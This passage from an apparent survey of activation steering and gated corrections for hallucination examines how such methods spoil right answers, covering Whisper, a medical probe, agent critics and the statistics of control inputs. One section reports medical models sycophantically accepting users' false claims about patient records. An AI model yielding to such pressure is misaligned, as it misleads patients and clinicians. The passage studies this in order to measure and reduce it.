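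They also ran something close to a random-direction test on captions. Replacing VCD's adjustment with random noise of similar size lowered CHAIR-S from 57.2% to 51.4%. Always taking the most likely token, with no adjustment, gave 50.0%. The CHAIR tables in both papers leave out recall and caption length, so some of these differences could come from how much detail the captions include.

The developers of these contrastive methods don't appear to have published a reply, but Chen and colleagues offer a partial defence. They split POPE accuracy by the correct answer:

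| Method | Present objects recognised | Absent objects invented | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.4% | 8.1% | 83.1% |
| SID | 78.3% | 8.9% | 84.7% |
| VCD | 76.6% | 10.4% | 83.1% |
| ICD | 72.9% | 7.0% | 82.9% |
| AvisC | 76.0% | 7.0% | 84.5% |

The methods differ mainly in what they contrast the image with. SID uses the least informative parts of the image, ICD adds a misleading instruction, and AvisC alters the model's representation of the image. ICD shifted the model towards "no", so it invented fewer objects but also missed more real ones. SID had the highest accuracy but invented more objects than the unmodified model. Only AvisC reduced both inventions and misses, which a uniform shift towards "yes" or "no" could not do. However, if the unmodified model sampled its answers at random, the rule against unlikely tokens could have produced some of that improvement.

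Differences of one or two points on POPE need care because how researchers read out the answer can affect the score more than the method does. In *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (2026), comparing the scores of eight tokens for "yes" and "no", instead of two that LLaVA-1.5-7B doesn't produce, changed a combined measure of precision and recall by 6.13 points. That is more than the gain reported in five of the six papers surveyed there, none of which states how it read out the answers.

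### Suppressing the components behind a false "yes"

Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, instead changed the outputs of components inside the model. To choose the components, they corrupted the image with noise, restored one attention layer or MLP block at a time to its normal output, and measured how much the right answer recovered. Some components had a larger effect when the model answered correctly, and others had a larger effect when it hallucinated. The researchers then multiplied the outputs of the second group by 0.25 or 0.5 on every question.

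They report reductions in hallucination of 40% to 76% on POPE's adversarial questions, with accuracy falling by no more than two points. They don't give recall for these settings, but the formula above supplies it:

| Model | Accuracy | Absent objects invented | Present objects recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 88.2% → 87.2% | 8.4% → 4.0% | 84.8% → 78.4% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 88.5% → 88.5% | 5.0% → 3.0% | 82.0% → 80.0% |
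| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 84.8% → 84.6% | 18.4% → 4.4% | 88.0% → 73.6% |
| InternVL3-8B | 88.4% → 86.4% | 15.6% → 5.6% | 92.4% → 78.4% |
| InternVL3-14B | 88.0% → 87.8% | 15.5% → 9.0% | 91.5% → 84.5% |

The 76% reduction was for Llama-3.2. That model's percentages are consistent with a test of 250 absent and 250 present objects. If those were the counts, suppression led the model to invent 35 fewer objects and recognise 36 fewer real ones. The model stopped recognising at least 16% of the real objects it had recognised before. On every model, recall fell by at least as many percentage points as hallucination did, so a shift towards answering "no" could explain most of the result.

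The percentages reported for three of the models are impossible with the stated 400 test questions but fit 500. The figures may therefore include the 100 questions Liu and colleagues used to choose their settings, which would make the method look somewhat better than it is.

Liu and colleagues found that suppressing randomly chosen components slightly increased hallucination on all three models they tried, so the choice of components matters. Suppressing the first group, which supports correct answers, reduced accuracy to about 50%, the level of guessing. They argue that the two groups therefore carry different information and don't simply control a bias towards "yes". But neither test shows whether suppressing the second group improves the model's judgement or only makes it more reluctant to say "yes". Adding a constant in favour of "no", as Bendre and colleagues did in favour of "yes",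 would have been a more direct comparison.

When they applied a version of ITI to InternVL3-8B, the strongest setting reduced recall on the selection questions from 94% to 78%, and they rejected it as an over-correction towards "no". Their preferred method also left the same model with a recall of 78%.

The same suppression reduced errors on AMBER, a benchmark that covers objects, their attributes and the relations between them. On questions about relations, the hallucination rate of Qwen3-VL fell by 16.5 points. However, the correct answer to every AMBER question that Liu and colleagues used was "no". A model that always answered "no" would have had a hallucination rate of zero, so these questions cannot measure the loss of true statements. Liu and colleagues present the suppression as a test of what the components do, not as a method ready for use.

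### One prompt for everything, or a choice of three

Prakash and colleagues tried to correct answers with prompts instead of steering, but prompts, like steering, can make right answers wrong. They tested four models on four datasets and reported the wrong answers that were corrected separately from the right answers that became wrong.

Their generic intervention gives every question the same reasoning prompt. The routed one first checks how the answer responds to a degraded image, a blank image and a prompt to check the answer again. For spatial questions, it also swaps the relation, for instance "left" for "right". The response that stands out most then determines the remedy:

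- if degrading the image matters most, the model looks at the visual evidence again, sometimes in an enhanced image;
- if the model stays confident with a blank image, the prompt tells it to rely on the picture instead of what is usually true;
- if the answer is unstable on re-checking, the prompt asks about the relation between the objects.

HallusionBench contains visual illusions and similar traps, VizWiz has photographs and questions from blind or low-vision people, and VSR tests spatial relations.

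| Model | Dataset | Accuracy before | Generic: repaired | Generic: harmed | Routed: repaired | Routed: harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | HallusionBench | 68.2% | 9.3% | 15.1% | 12.6% | 4.9% |
| | POPE | 86.9% | 11.9% | 1.9% | 10.2% | 2.3% |
| | VizWiz | 54.0% | 5.9% | 9.2% | 7.8% | 9.9% |
| | VSR | 71.8% | 22.9% | 8.2% | 8.3% | 3.7% |
| LLaVA-Mistral | HallusionBench | 52.6% | 8.2% | 10.6% | 12.0% | 8.4% |
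| | POPE | 89.1% | 6.8% | 1.2% | 8.1% | 0.8% |
| | VizWiz | 54.9% | 14.5% | 21.4% | 14.3% | 17.4% |
| | VSR | 70.3% | 5.0% | 4.2% | 5.9% | 2.1% |
| LLaVA-Vicuna | HallusionBench | 47.7% | 6.4% | 6.6% | 13.3% | 9.0% |
| | POPE | 88.6% | 17.7% | 1.7% | 16.0% | 1.6% |
| | VizWiz | 53.9% | 11.5% | 8.9% | 9.1% | 8.8% |
| | VSR | 51.5% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-VL | HallusionBench | 74.4% | 8.6% | 6.6% | 16.5% | 5.8% |
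| | POPE | 88.9% | 6.7% | 1.3% | 6.7% | 1.9% |
| | VizWiz | 61.3% | 5.2% | 4.5% | 6.0% | 7.3% |
| | VSR | 87.4% | 18.6% | 15.5% | 20.9% | 2.7% |

The last row shows the largest difference between the generic and routed prompts. Qwen3-VL first answered 297 of the 340 VSR questions correctly. The generic prompt fixed 8 of the model's 43 errors but spoiled 46 right answers, which lowered accuracy to 76.2%. The routed prompts fixed 9 and spoiled 8, for an accuracy of 87.6%. The repair rates are nearly the same, so they alone would give little reason to prefer either method.

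Routing avoided most of the damage on VSR, but its net gain was only one correct answer. Across all 58,440 outputs, accuracy was 76.6% with no intervention, 75.9% with routing and 75.7% with the generic prompt. The pooled harm rates, 3.9% and 4.1%, are lower than most in the table because POPE supplies 62% of the outputs and has low harm rates. On VizWiz, where people may be unable to check the answer themselves, routing spoiled between 7% and 17% of right answers.

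It isn't clear that routing works by finding the cause of the error. Three people labelled a sample of answers, and for the 107 with a clear cause, the scores used for routing matched the final label 36% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing among three causes. This is weak evidence, because the annotators often disagreed with one another. But the routed prompts may do less harm just because they are less disruptive than the generic one. Choosing among the three routed prompts at random would test this.

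### Real speech as a control for Whisper

*AudioSAE* (Aparin, Sadekova et al., 2026) steered the speech-recognition model Whisper-small to stop it from treating music and background noise as speech, and used real speech as the control.

They used a sparse autoencoder to break Whisper's activations into 6,144 features. They trained a classifier on those features to predict when Whisper would mistake a non-speech recording for speech, and picked the 100 features that most influenced its predictions. To steer Whisper, they raised or lowered each of these 100 features by a fixed strength α, in the direction that makes a mistake less likely, and converted the result back into activations.

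Whisper estimates the probability that a recording contains no speech. Aparin and colleagues counted a false detection whenever that estimate fell below 0.5 for a recording without speech. For the control, they measured the word error rate on clear recordings of people reading aloud. The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript.

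| | Unsteered | Strength 1 | Strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False detections, Musan | 33% | 12% | 0% |
| False detections, FSD50K | 26% | 9% | 1% |
| False detections, WHAM | 51% | 14% | 3% |
| Word error rate, real speech | 5.2% | 5.5% | 98.4% |

At a strength of 1, steering removed about two-thirds of the false detections and added only 0.3 errors per hundred words of speech. At 3, it removed nearly all the false detections but made Whisper's transcripts of speech useless. A model that wrote nothing would have done about as well on both measures, because an empty transcript has no false detections and a word error rate of 100%. Without the last row of the table, 3 would look like the best setting.

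The result at a strength of 1 is encouraging, especially since the 100 features came from FSD50K and also worked on the other two collections. But a false detection is a judgement that speech is present, not a count of invented words, so the reduction in false transcripts could be larger or smaller. The speech was also clear and easy to recognise, so few of Whisper's correct answers had the narrow margins that steering tends to overturn. Quiet speech, or speech over the kinds of noise that steering stops Whisper from detecting as speech, would be a harder and probably more informative control.

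## Steering only when an error is predicted

At a strength of 3, steering ruined Whisper's transcripts of real speech because it was applied to every recording, including those Whisper would have got right. The main remedy is a gate that allows steering only when an error seems likely, as in Simhi, Herzig and colleagues' selective steering and Li and Li's procedure for tool calls. The remaining harm depends on how often the gate mistakenly allows steering on right answers.

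### The arithmetic of a gate

The calculation that linked Li and Li's two figures for harm works for any gate that leaves outputs unchanged while it is shut. If f is the gate's false-alarm rate (the share of initially right outputs on which it opens) and q is the share of those outputs that steering then spoils,

harm rate = f · q

In the same way, the repair rate is the share of errors the gate catches times the share of those that steering corrects.

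Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, and steering corrects 40% of the wrong answers it is applied to and makes 10% of the right ones wrong. If a gate applies steering to 70% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones, the harm rate (the share of right answers made wrong) is 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5%.

| | Wrong answers touched | Repaired | Right answers touched | Spoiled | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
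| No gate | 100 | 40 | 900 | 90 | −50 |
| Gate | 70 | 28 | 45 | 4.5 | +23.5 |

The gate helps by raising the share of steered answers that were originally wrong from 10% to 61%. At these rates, steering fixes as many answers as it breaks when 20% of the steered answers were originally wrong (0.10 / (0.10 + 0.40)).

The example assumes that steering is no more likely to spoil the right answers a gate selects than other right answers. This may be optimistic, because a gate based on signs of uncertainty will tend to select right answers with narrow margins. If steering spoiled 40% of the selected right answers, the net gain would fall from 23.5 to 10.

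Many gates also check the output repeatedly as the model writes, so they have many chances to open by mistake. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per token and independent errors, a gate would open at least once in 18% of correct 200-token answers (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰). False alarms probably cluster, which would lower this figure, but the false-alarm rate per answer can still be far higher than the rate per token.

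### A gate for medical errors

The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from Ant Group's AI security laboratory, describes probes that read a model's activations as it generates text. The medical version, SingProbe-Med, monitors AntAngelMed, a 100-billion-parameter medical model, for errors such as wrong doses and drugs unsafe for a particular group of patients.

Its gate combines four scores. The first estimates whether the text is making a clinically important statement, and the gate stays shut unless this score is high. The second estimates whether the answer as a whole is heading towards harmful advice. If the second score is very high, the gate opens. If it is moderate, the gate opens only if there is also a sign that an error is likely within the next 32 tokens or has just appeared.

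The correction adds no steering vector. A second copy of the model, finetuned on dangerous medical answers, scores the same next token, and the system replaces the original scores with

new score = (1 + α) · score − α · risky copy's score

for the 50 most likely tokens, with α = 2. Like contrastive decoding for images, this changes which token the model picks and leaves its activations alone. The results are therefore better evidence about gates than about steering.

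The researchers ran each prompt with and without the intervention and classed every answer as an error, safe or uncertain.

| Change in the answer | Counted among | All such answers | Those where the gate opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error to safe or uncertain | Initial errors | 25.03% | 30.27% |
| Error to safe | Initial errors | 12.58% | 15.22% |
| Safe to error or uncertain | Initially safe answers | 1.84% | 6.78% |

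The intervention improved a quarter of the errors, but only half of those improvements were full repairs. It harmed 1.84% of all safe answers and 6.78% of the safe answers it was applied to, which is q. Dividing the first rate by the second gives the gate's false-alarm rate, 27%. The same division for errors shows that the gate caught 83% of them. Since the gate opened on more than a quarter of the safe answers, the low harm rate came partly from the correction spoiling few of the answers it was applied to.

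At these rates, the intervention would fully repair as many answers as it spoils when accuracy is 87%. At a threshold meant to allow 10% false alarms, the gate caught 51.7% of harmful answers, and 92.3% of its alarms were correct. Together, these figures imply that about 70% of the test answers were harmful, so accuracy was far below 87%. In 1,000 such answers, the intervention would fully repair 88 errors and spoil about 6 safe answers. If only 5% were harmful, it would repair 6 and spoil 17.

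A stricter gate would help. If its false-alarm rate were 10%, and steered answers were still harmed and fully repaired at the same rates, harm would fall to about 0.7% and full repairs to about 8%. This would raise the break-even accuracy to 92%.

The gate may activate too late to repair some errors. Only 55% of its first activations on harmful answers came by the point where a reader could confirm the error. *Steering When Necessary* (2025) found that a model steered after its text had gone wrong, without going back to rewrite it, scored lower than the unsteered model on TruthfulQA's joint measure of truth and informativeness.

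The *SingProbe Technical Report* also compares the gate with constant intervention on six general benchmarks. Constant intervention lowered the score on AIME, a mathematics competition, from 66.7% to 60.0%. The gate never opened on AIME or four of the other benchmarks, so those scores did not change. It opened on 4.7% of HealthBench, a set of health conversations, and the score there rose slightly.

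Telling a mathematics problem from a drug recommendation is much easier than telling a right dose from a wrong one, so these benchmarks are an easy test of a medical gate. An earlier experiment on refusal also involved an easy distinction. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), steering every prompt cut the MMLU score from 68.8% to 36.0%, while steering only prompts that a classifier judged unsafe kept it at 66.2%. The SingProbe team does not report results for constant intervention on the medical test itself, which would have shown how much harm the gate prevents there.

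### Varying the strength with the input

A gate doesn't have to be fully open or shut. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, multiply the steering at each token and layer by a classifier's estimate, p, that the activation belongs to the unwanted kind. With an ordinary steering vector, the steered activation becomes

h′ = h + p·αv

In the earlier example of three questions, no single strength corrected question A (margin −1.0, gaining 0.5 per unit of strength) without making the answer to question B wrong (margin +0.6, losing 0.4 per unit). Multiplying α by p gives each question its own strength. If α is 2.5 and the classifier gives A a p of 0.9 and B a p of 0.1, the strengths are 2.25 and 0.25. The margins become +0.125 and +0.5, so both answers are right.

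Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues tested the method on toxic text, not hallucination. They used 32 toxic sentences, 32 harmless sentences to steer towards, and 32 other harmless sentences as controls. They trained the classifier to separate the toxic sentences from the controls. Keeping the controls separate from the target matters when the target is narrow. If the aim is to produce refusals, for instance, the controls should be ordinary answers, because steering must not change those.

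They combined the scaling with three steering methods on three models. For each combination, they chose the setting that gave the least toxicity while raising perplexity by at most 5% and lowering MMLU by at most 3%. Scaling reduced toxicity further in all nine cases. On Qwen2.5-7B, contrastive activation addition with a constant strength cut toxicity from 29.4% to 14.2%, and scaling cut it to 9.8%, with MMLU at 73% in both cases.

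The benefit here was less toxicity for about the same loss of general ability. The results don't include a harm rate. Toxicity is probably easier to detect than a factual error, because it often shows in the words themselves.

### PCNet on hallucinations

*Hallucination as an Anomaly* (Nielsen, Cunegatti et al., 2026) applies a correction only when a detector predicts hallucination, and tests this on four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The detector, PCNet, learns the distribution of activations in factual answers and triggers the correction when the current activation is improbable under that distribution. The paper combines PCNet with five existing correction methods, including ITI and DoLa, and with a new one. The new method looks ahead from several likely tokens and favours those that lead to more normal activations, so it changes which token is chosen without editing activations.

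Each test had 150 right answers and 150 hallucinations, so a perfect gate would open on 50%. PCNet opened on 41% for Llama-3.1-8B, 45% for Qwen3-4B, 58% for Mistral-7B and 78% for Llama-3.2-1B. On that last model, even if the gate caught every hallucination, it must have opened on at least 56% of the right answers. (This takes the rate as a share of prompts. The paper also defines it once as a share of decoding steps.)

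Without the gate, the six methods corrupted 54–64% of right answers on average. With it, 77–79% survived, which implies that 21–23% were still corrupted. The paper's abstract says that gating reduced corruption to 53.7%, but its results table defines that figure as the rate without the gate.

The scores on TriviaQA, which began at 50% because of the even split, show how differently the methods responded:

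| Method | Always on | Gated |
|---|---|---|
| ITI | 2% | 50% |
| DoLa | 50% | 72% |
| SADI, which adapts its steering to the input | 56% | 75% |
| Nielsen and colleagues' method | 49% | 72% |

With the gate, ITI no longer caused a severe drop in accuracy, but accuracy was only the same as without steering. PCNet detected hallucinations on TriviaQA with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98, so the lack of a net gain seems to come mainly from the correction.

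These hallucinations may also be easier to detect and repair than a model's ordinary mistakes. The paper's examples include "PARIS" as Henry VIII's second wife and "Borgia" as the company that owns the carmaker Seat, which look like answers to other questions. A model could repair such an error just by answering the question again.

### False claims about patient records

Some gates detect a trigger in the user's message instead of predicting an error from the model's own answer. *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (Tripathi, Neupane and colleagues, 2026) steered MedGemma-1.5-4B and Gemma-3-12B when a user made a false claim about a patient's record or pressed the model to change its answer. Each of these two cases had its own detector and its own steering directions, applied to a few attention heads as in ITI. The detector's output,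 between 0 and 1, set the steering strength, which faded after the first few tokens of the reply.

As controls, they asked each model 600 normal questions and 25 questions meant to trigger the gate legitimately. The hallucination gate opened on about 4% of questions and the sycophancy gate on about 2%. The average similarity in meaning between steered and unsteered answers was 0.997 out of 1, and the overlap in wording was about 0.98.

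Similarity is a poor measure of correctness here, because changing "4.2 mmol/L" to "6.2 mmol/L" in a long answer alters hardly any of its text. Most of the answers in the averages were also ones that the gate left unsteered. If those answers did not change, the 4–6% that it steered had an average overlap of only about 0.5 to 0.7. Some of the changes could be harmless rewording, but Tripathi and colleagues don't report how many right answers became wrong.

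Their main test does count both gains and losses. Each model had 600 conversations, each starting with a neutral question followed by four increasingly forceful attempts to make the model accept a false fact. Steering made MedGemma keep the right answer for longer in 551 conversations and accept the false fact earlier in 12. For Gemma, the figures were 487 and 48. A gain could mean keeping the right answer for only one more message, but gains far outnumbered losses, especially for MedGemma, which accepted the false fact in 570 conversations without steering.

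The opposite case is a user who correctly contradicts the model. Tripathi and colleagues planted a wrong answer in 100 conversations and had the user ask the model to check the record again. The hallucination gate opened almost fully on MedGemma (average strength 0.99) and about halfway on Gemma. In two cases, MedGemma then denied information that was in the record, while Gemma did so in none. The gate barely reduced steering on MedGemma, so the low number of failures depended on how the model responded to steering. The count covers only explicit denials, and the paper doesn't report how many occurred without steering.

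### An accurate critic and a 26-point loss

An intervention can do harm even when failures are predicted accurately. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model as a critic to predict, from an AI agent's steps, whether the agent would fail its task. When the predicted chance of failure is above 60%, the system either undoes the agent's last action and lets it try again, or adds a warning to the prompt. Neither intervention changes the agent's activations.

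They ran the same tasks with and without the critic and measured recovery and disruption, which are the repair and harm rates for whole tasks. By the break-even formula, the intervention helps only if the initial failure rate exceeds disruption / (recovery + disruption).

The critic had an AUROC of 0.94 on held-out steps, but undoing actions cut MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 64% to 38% on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require several facts. This drop implies a disruption rate of at least 41%. The best setting left GLM-4.7 unchanged at 70.3% and lowered Qwen3-8B from 57.0% to 54.7%.

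One run of Qwen3-8B shows how an accurate critic can do harm. The agent completed 58 of 100 tasks without intervention. The critic intervened at least three times on 78 tasks, although only 42 would have failed, so it interrupted at least 36 of the 58 successes. The intervention turned 7 failures into successes and 11 successes into failures. By the formula, it would have helped only if the agent's failure rate without intervention had exceeded 53%, and that rate was 42%.

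Many of these agents already had the right answer when the critic interrupted them. In one case, the agent immediately identified Laurie Metcalf as the star of *Roseanne* who appeared in *Scream 2*. After the critic intervened, the agent started searching, and the critic kept intervening until the agent ran out of steps without answering. The share of HotPotQA tasks that MiniMax left unanswered rose from 3% to 46%.

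Vasudev and colleagues conclude that the main limit is how well the agent copes with being corrected, and that better prediction would add little. Their calculation for a perfect critic supports only part of this. Such a critic would intervene only on tasks that would otherwise fail, raising MiniMax's success rate by four points, to 68%. But that is 30 points above the 38% reached with the real critic, and nearly all of that difference would come from not disrupting tasks that would have succeeded anyway.

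*Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) found a similar gap when steering models to keep their answers after a user questioned them. A perfect gate, given whether the first answer was right, would have raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 6.9 points. Learned gates with an AUROC of up to 0.81 gained at most 0.4 points.

The critic did help where failure was common. On ALFWorld, a simulated household, adding a warning raised Qwen3-8B's success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%. Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks to estimate the three rates before using a critic. When success is this rare, a pilot of that size contains only a few successful tasks, so its estimate of disruption will be very rough.

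### When a gate makes control inputs unnecessary

A gate makes control inputs unnecessary only if it cannot open on a right output and changes nothing while shut. The program suggested earlier for the web agent checks whether an action is on the permitted list. It meets both conditions as long as "right" means only that the action is listed, so there is no need to estimate its false-alarm rate. A gate that scales steering strength continuously, as in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, fails the second condition because even a low p leaves some steering in place.

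When a gate predicts errors from activations, researchers still need controls, but for two other measurements. They first need right outputs from realistic use to measure how often the gate opens on them. Then they need enough right outputs on which it opened to measure the harm from steering. Collecting this second group can require many right answers. If the gate opens on 2% of them, 1,000 right answers yield only 20.

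Forcing the gate open on every control input provides more cases, but it may underestimate the harm if the gate tends to open on correct answers that steering easily changes. It seems better to add inputs that the model gets right but that resemble the gate's triggers, such as an unusual but correct dose or a user who is right to object. Researchers can estimate how much this harm would matter in practice from the gate's false-alarm rate on ordinary inputs when it isn't forced open.

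Comparing the gate with one that opens equally often at random shows whether it selects the right cases. For Qwen3-8B on HotPotQA, the success rate was 51% when the critic chose when to intervene and 49% when interventions occurred at random at the same rate. *VERS* (2026) steers reasoning models away from needless doubt and uses a probe to decide when to suspend steering so that useful checks can continue. Accuracy was 86.75% with the probe and 87.75% with random pauses. Both gates limited how often the intervention occurred but did little or nothing to direct it to the cases that needed it.

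## Reading a small change on the control inputs

A gate or a modest steering strength may remove most of the damage but still leave accuracy on the control inputs a point or two below where it started. The drop could be due to chance, since a model's answers vary from run to run, or to grading mistakes. It could also be general disturbance that any vector of the same size would cause, or damage specific to the steering vector. A single steered run on questions the model got right once is not enough to distinguish these causes.

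### Right on one run, wrong on the next

Suppose a model that samples its tokens at random answers 700 questions. It always gets 460 of them right and always gets 160 wrong. On the other 80, it is right half the time. In a first run, the model gets the 460 right and, by chance, about 40 of the 80. A researcher keeps those 500 questions as control inputs.

On a second run, still without steering, the model gets the 460 right again but only about 20 of the 40. It scores about 480 out of 500, so doing nothing appears to have a harm rate of 4%. Of the 200 questions the model first got wrong, 40 were unlucky, and about 20 of these now come out right, for an apparent repair rate of 10%. Accuracy over all 700 questions has not changed.

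Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Let p be the model's chance of answering a given question correctly, and let E denote an average over all the questions. For the questions that the first run got right,

expected score on a second run = E[p²] / E[p]

In the example, this is 480/500. The score is 100% only if every p is either 0 or 1.

Runs can differ even when the model always takes the most likely token (a sampling temperature of 0). Computers round their intermediate results, and the rounding errors depend on the order of the calculations, which can vary with the hardware and with the other requests in the same batch. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) ran Llama-3.1 8B twice on 25,282 benchmark questions with the same command. Accuracy moved by only 0.02 points, but 1.31% of the individual scores changed. Since accuracy was about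 42%, the second run must have gotten about 1.5% of the first run's right answers wrong. This figure was about 3% when they changed the serving software, the number of GPUs or the type of GPU.

Changes in wording are much more common. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) repeated identical prompts at a temperature of 0 and got distinct outputs in about 24% of runs with GPT-4o-mini and 9% with Llama-3.1-8B. Most of these differences probably didn't change the answer's meaning. According to *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, the variation that remains at temperature 0 is limited to the few items on which the model's top two options are nearly tied. In the margin model, these answers have the smallest margins, so steering is also most likely to change them.

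### Fresh runs and a placebo

The remedy is to select the control inputs on one run and score them on fresh ones. Each input then needs at least three fresh runs: one without steering, one with the steering vector and one with a random vector. The example might continue like this:

| Run on the 500 control inputs | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Selection run | 500 | 0 |
| Fresh run without steering | 480 | 20 |
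| Random direction | 474 | 26 |
| Steering vector | 470 | 30 |

Steering has a harm rate of 6% relative to the selection run. Chance accounts for four of those six points, leaving two attributable to steering. The random vector lost 1.2 points more than the fresh unsteered run, so general disturbance could explain more than half of those two points.

A stricter selection rule would reduce the chance losses. A question that the model gets right half the time has only a 1 in 32 chance of passing five selection runs. But a strict rule removes many of the answers that steering can most easily spoil. It seems better to keep those answers and do the fresh unsteered run.

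Sheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?*, used a placebo of this kind on a simulated robot arm. Their method corrects the arm with a small network rather than a steering vector. When the arm stalls, the network takes over for 40 steps and then returns control to the original model. They ran every scene with and without this correction, then once more without it.

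| Task | Failures that then succeeded: corrected | Plain re-run | Successes that then failed: corrected | Plain re-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammering a block | 63.5% | 43.2% | 29.1% | 36.8% |
| Rotating a QR code | 40.7% | 43.3% | 25.2% | 27.9% |
| Placing an object to the left | 22.5% | 20.8% | 30.4% | 33.6% |
| Placing an object to the right | 21.5% | 21.5% | 44.2% | 41.8% |

On the hammering task, the correction appears to spoil 29% of successes, but re-running without it spoils 37%. The true repair effect is about 20 points instead of 63.5. On the QR code task, the correction appears to repair 41% of failures, but re-running without it does just as well.

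The net effect is an average over all questions and needs no such adjustment. Regression to the mean biases the repair and harm rates but not the net effect, because a plain re-run gains as many successes as it loses on average. For hammering, Sheng and colleagues found that the correction raised success by 13.5 points (95% interval 9.4 to 17.7). They detected no change on the other three tasks.

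The unsteered run should also happen at the same time as the steered one. Over eleven rounds with identical code and scenes, the robot's success rate without correction varied by 14.5 points, more than random sampling would explain. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) included a run at zero steering strength in a steering experiment to measure drift between the researchers' copy of the model and the software that had produced the original responses.

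### Matching the disturbance

A random vector of the same length as the steering vector may disturb the model much less, as happened with Inference-Time Intervention. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, instead rescale each random vector until it changes the model's predictions on unrelated prompts by a set amount, the same as for the steering vector. They measure that change by the KL divergence,

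KL = Σ p · log(p/q)

where p is a token's probability without steering, q is its probability with steering, and the sum runs over the vocabulary.

They also built comparison vectors from the original contrasting pairs, reversing about half of the pairs at random. This is meant to remove the vector's meaning while keeping everything else about its construction. But a quarter of these vectors still had a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 with the original vector. Only four of the 320 had a larger effect than the original, and all four had a similarity above 0.8. If a comparison vector does as much harm as the steering vector, the cause isn't necessarily general disturbance, because the two vectors may be nearly the same.

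The comparison also has to measure harm. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, tested each chosen steering setting against 20 random directions of matched length and found that the steering vectors changed the target behaviour far more. This is good evidence that the benefit is specific to the vector, but Raj did not score the random directions on general abilities, so the test does not show whether the harm is also specific to it.

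Reversing the vector can also help interpret a small change. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, found that weak steering sometimes improved scores unrelated to its target. The gains disappeared or became losses when they reversed the vector, so the gains evidently depended on its direction.

Comparing the steering vector with a random vector mainly helps researchers decide what to change, since the harm to users is the same either way. If a random vector does as much harm, that is a reason to lower the steering strength or preserve the activation's length. If the harm is specific to the steering vector, researchers need a different vector or a better gate.

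### Mistakes in grading

A grader with the same error rates on both runs tends to understate harm. If it fails 5% of right answers and passes 10% of wrong ones, a true drop of 2 points in accuracy will appear as 2 × (1 − 0.05 − 0.10), or 1.7 points.

Grading mistakes that depend on wording can make steering look harmful when it isn't. Suppose steering rewords 40% of 500 right answers without changing their meaning, and an exact-match grader rejects 3% of the reworded ones. The grader will then mark six right answers wrong, lowering measured accuracy by 1.2 points.

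Language models used as graders add their own variation. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two OpenAI models compare the same pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's usual verdict on that pair. At a temperature of 0, 2.8% of one model's verdicts and 7.9% of the other's still differed. These were small, older models choosing between two good answers, and grading an answer as right or wrong should be more consistent. A consistent grader can still be wrong, though, and when Luo and colleagues checked an automatic judge against three human raters, it did not meet their standard.

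The important cases are the inputs on which the two runs received different grades, and there are few enough for people to check by hand. In the example, there are 30 out of 500, as the next table shows. People need to read both outputs for each input without knowing which one was steered. Reading a sample of the other outputs would reveal harms that the grader missed.

### A test on the answers that changed

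To compare the fresh unsteered run with the steered one, researchers should match the results input by input:

| | Right with steering | Wrong with steering |
|---|---|---|
| **Right on the fresh unsteered run** | 460 | 20 |
| **Wrong on the fresh unsteered run** | 10 | 10 |

McNemar's test uses only the 30 inputs on which the runs disagree. If steering made no overall difference, each of these would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. Thirty tosses give a split at least as uneven as 20 to 10 in 9.9% of cases, so the result is not significant at the usual 5% level. A one-sided test, which counts only splits towards harm, gives 4.9%, which is significant. Because the choice of test can change the conclusion, there is good reason to choose the test in advance.

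Using the selection run as the baseline would invalidate the test. The model got every control input right on that run, so every change must be a loss. Even the fresh unsteered run would show 20 losses and no gains, a split that chance would produce only about twice in a million tries. The test would therefore appear to show harm even though no steering was applied.

With enough questions, the test can detect very small drops. Kübler and colleagues used a one-sided version to check models that store some of their numbers less precisely to save memory. With about 20,000 questions, it detected a drop of 0.3 points on the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3.

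The test detects an imbalance between losses and gains, so it can miss changes that cancel out. One compressed version of Llama-3.1 8B changed 8.7% of the scores with almost no effect on accuracy. That implies it made about 10% of the right answers wrong, far more than the 1.5% from a plain re-run, and corrected an equal number of wrong ones. Cancellation is less of a problem on a control set, which contains few wrong answers to correct.

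### Why "not significant" does not mean "harmless"

In the example, steering lowered accuracy by 2.0 points, with a 95% interval from a gain of 0.1 points to a loss of 4.1. The data are compatible with no harm and with a loss about twice the one observed.

Raj took steering settings that had passed a check on three general benchmarks and tested them on 64 school mathematics problems. Accuracy fell by 10.2 points on average across 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction, but in 42 of them the interval for the change included zero. Someone who had tested only one of those 42 could have reported no significant loss of mathematical ability.

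In a non-inferiority test, the researcher first sets a margin, the largest acceptable loss, and assumes that steering does at least that much harm, instead of assuming it does none. Steering passes only if the data rule this out, which means the upper end of the confidence interval for the loss must fall below the margin. The one-sided 95% bound in the example is 3.8 points, so steering would pass with a margin of 4 points and fail with a margin of 2. Setting the margin beforehand prevents a researcher from choosing 4 after seeing the result.

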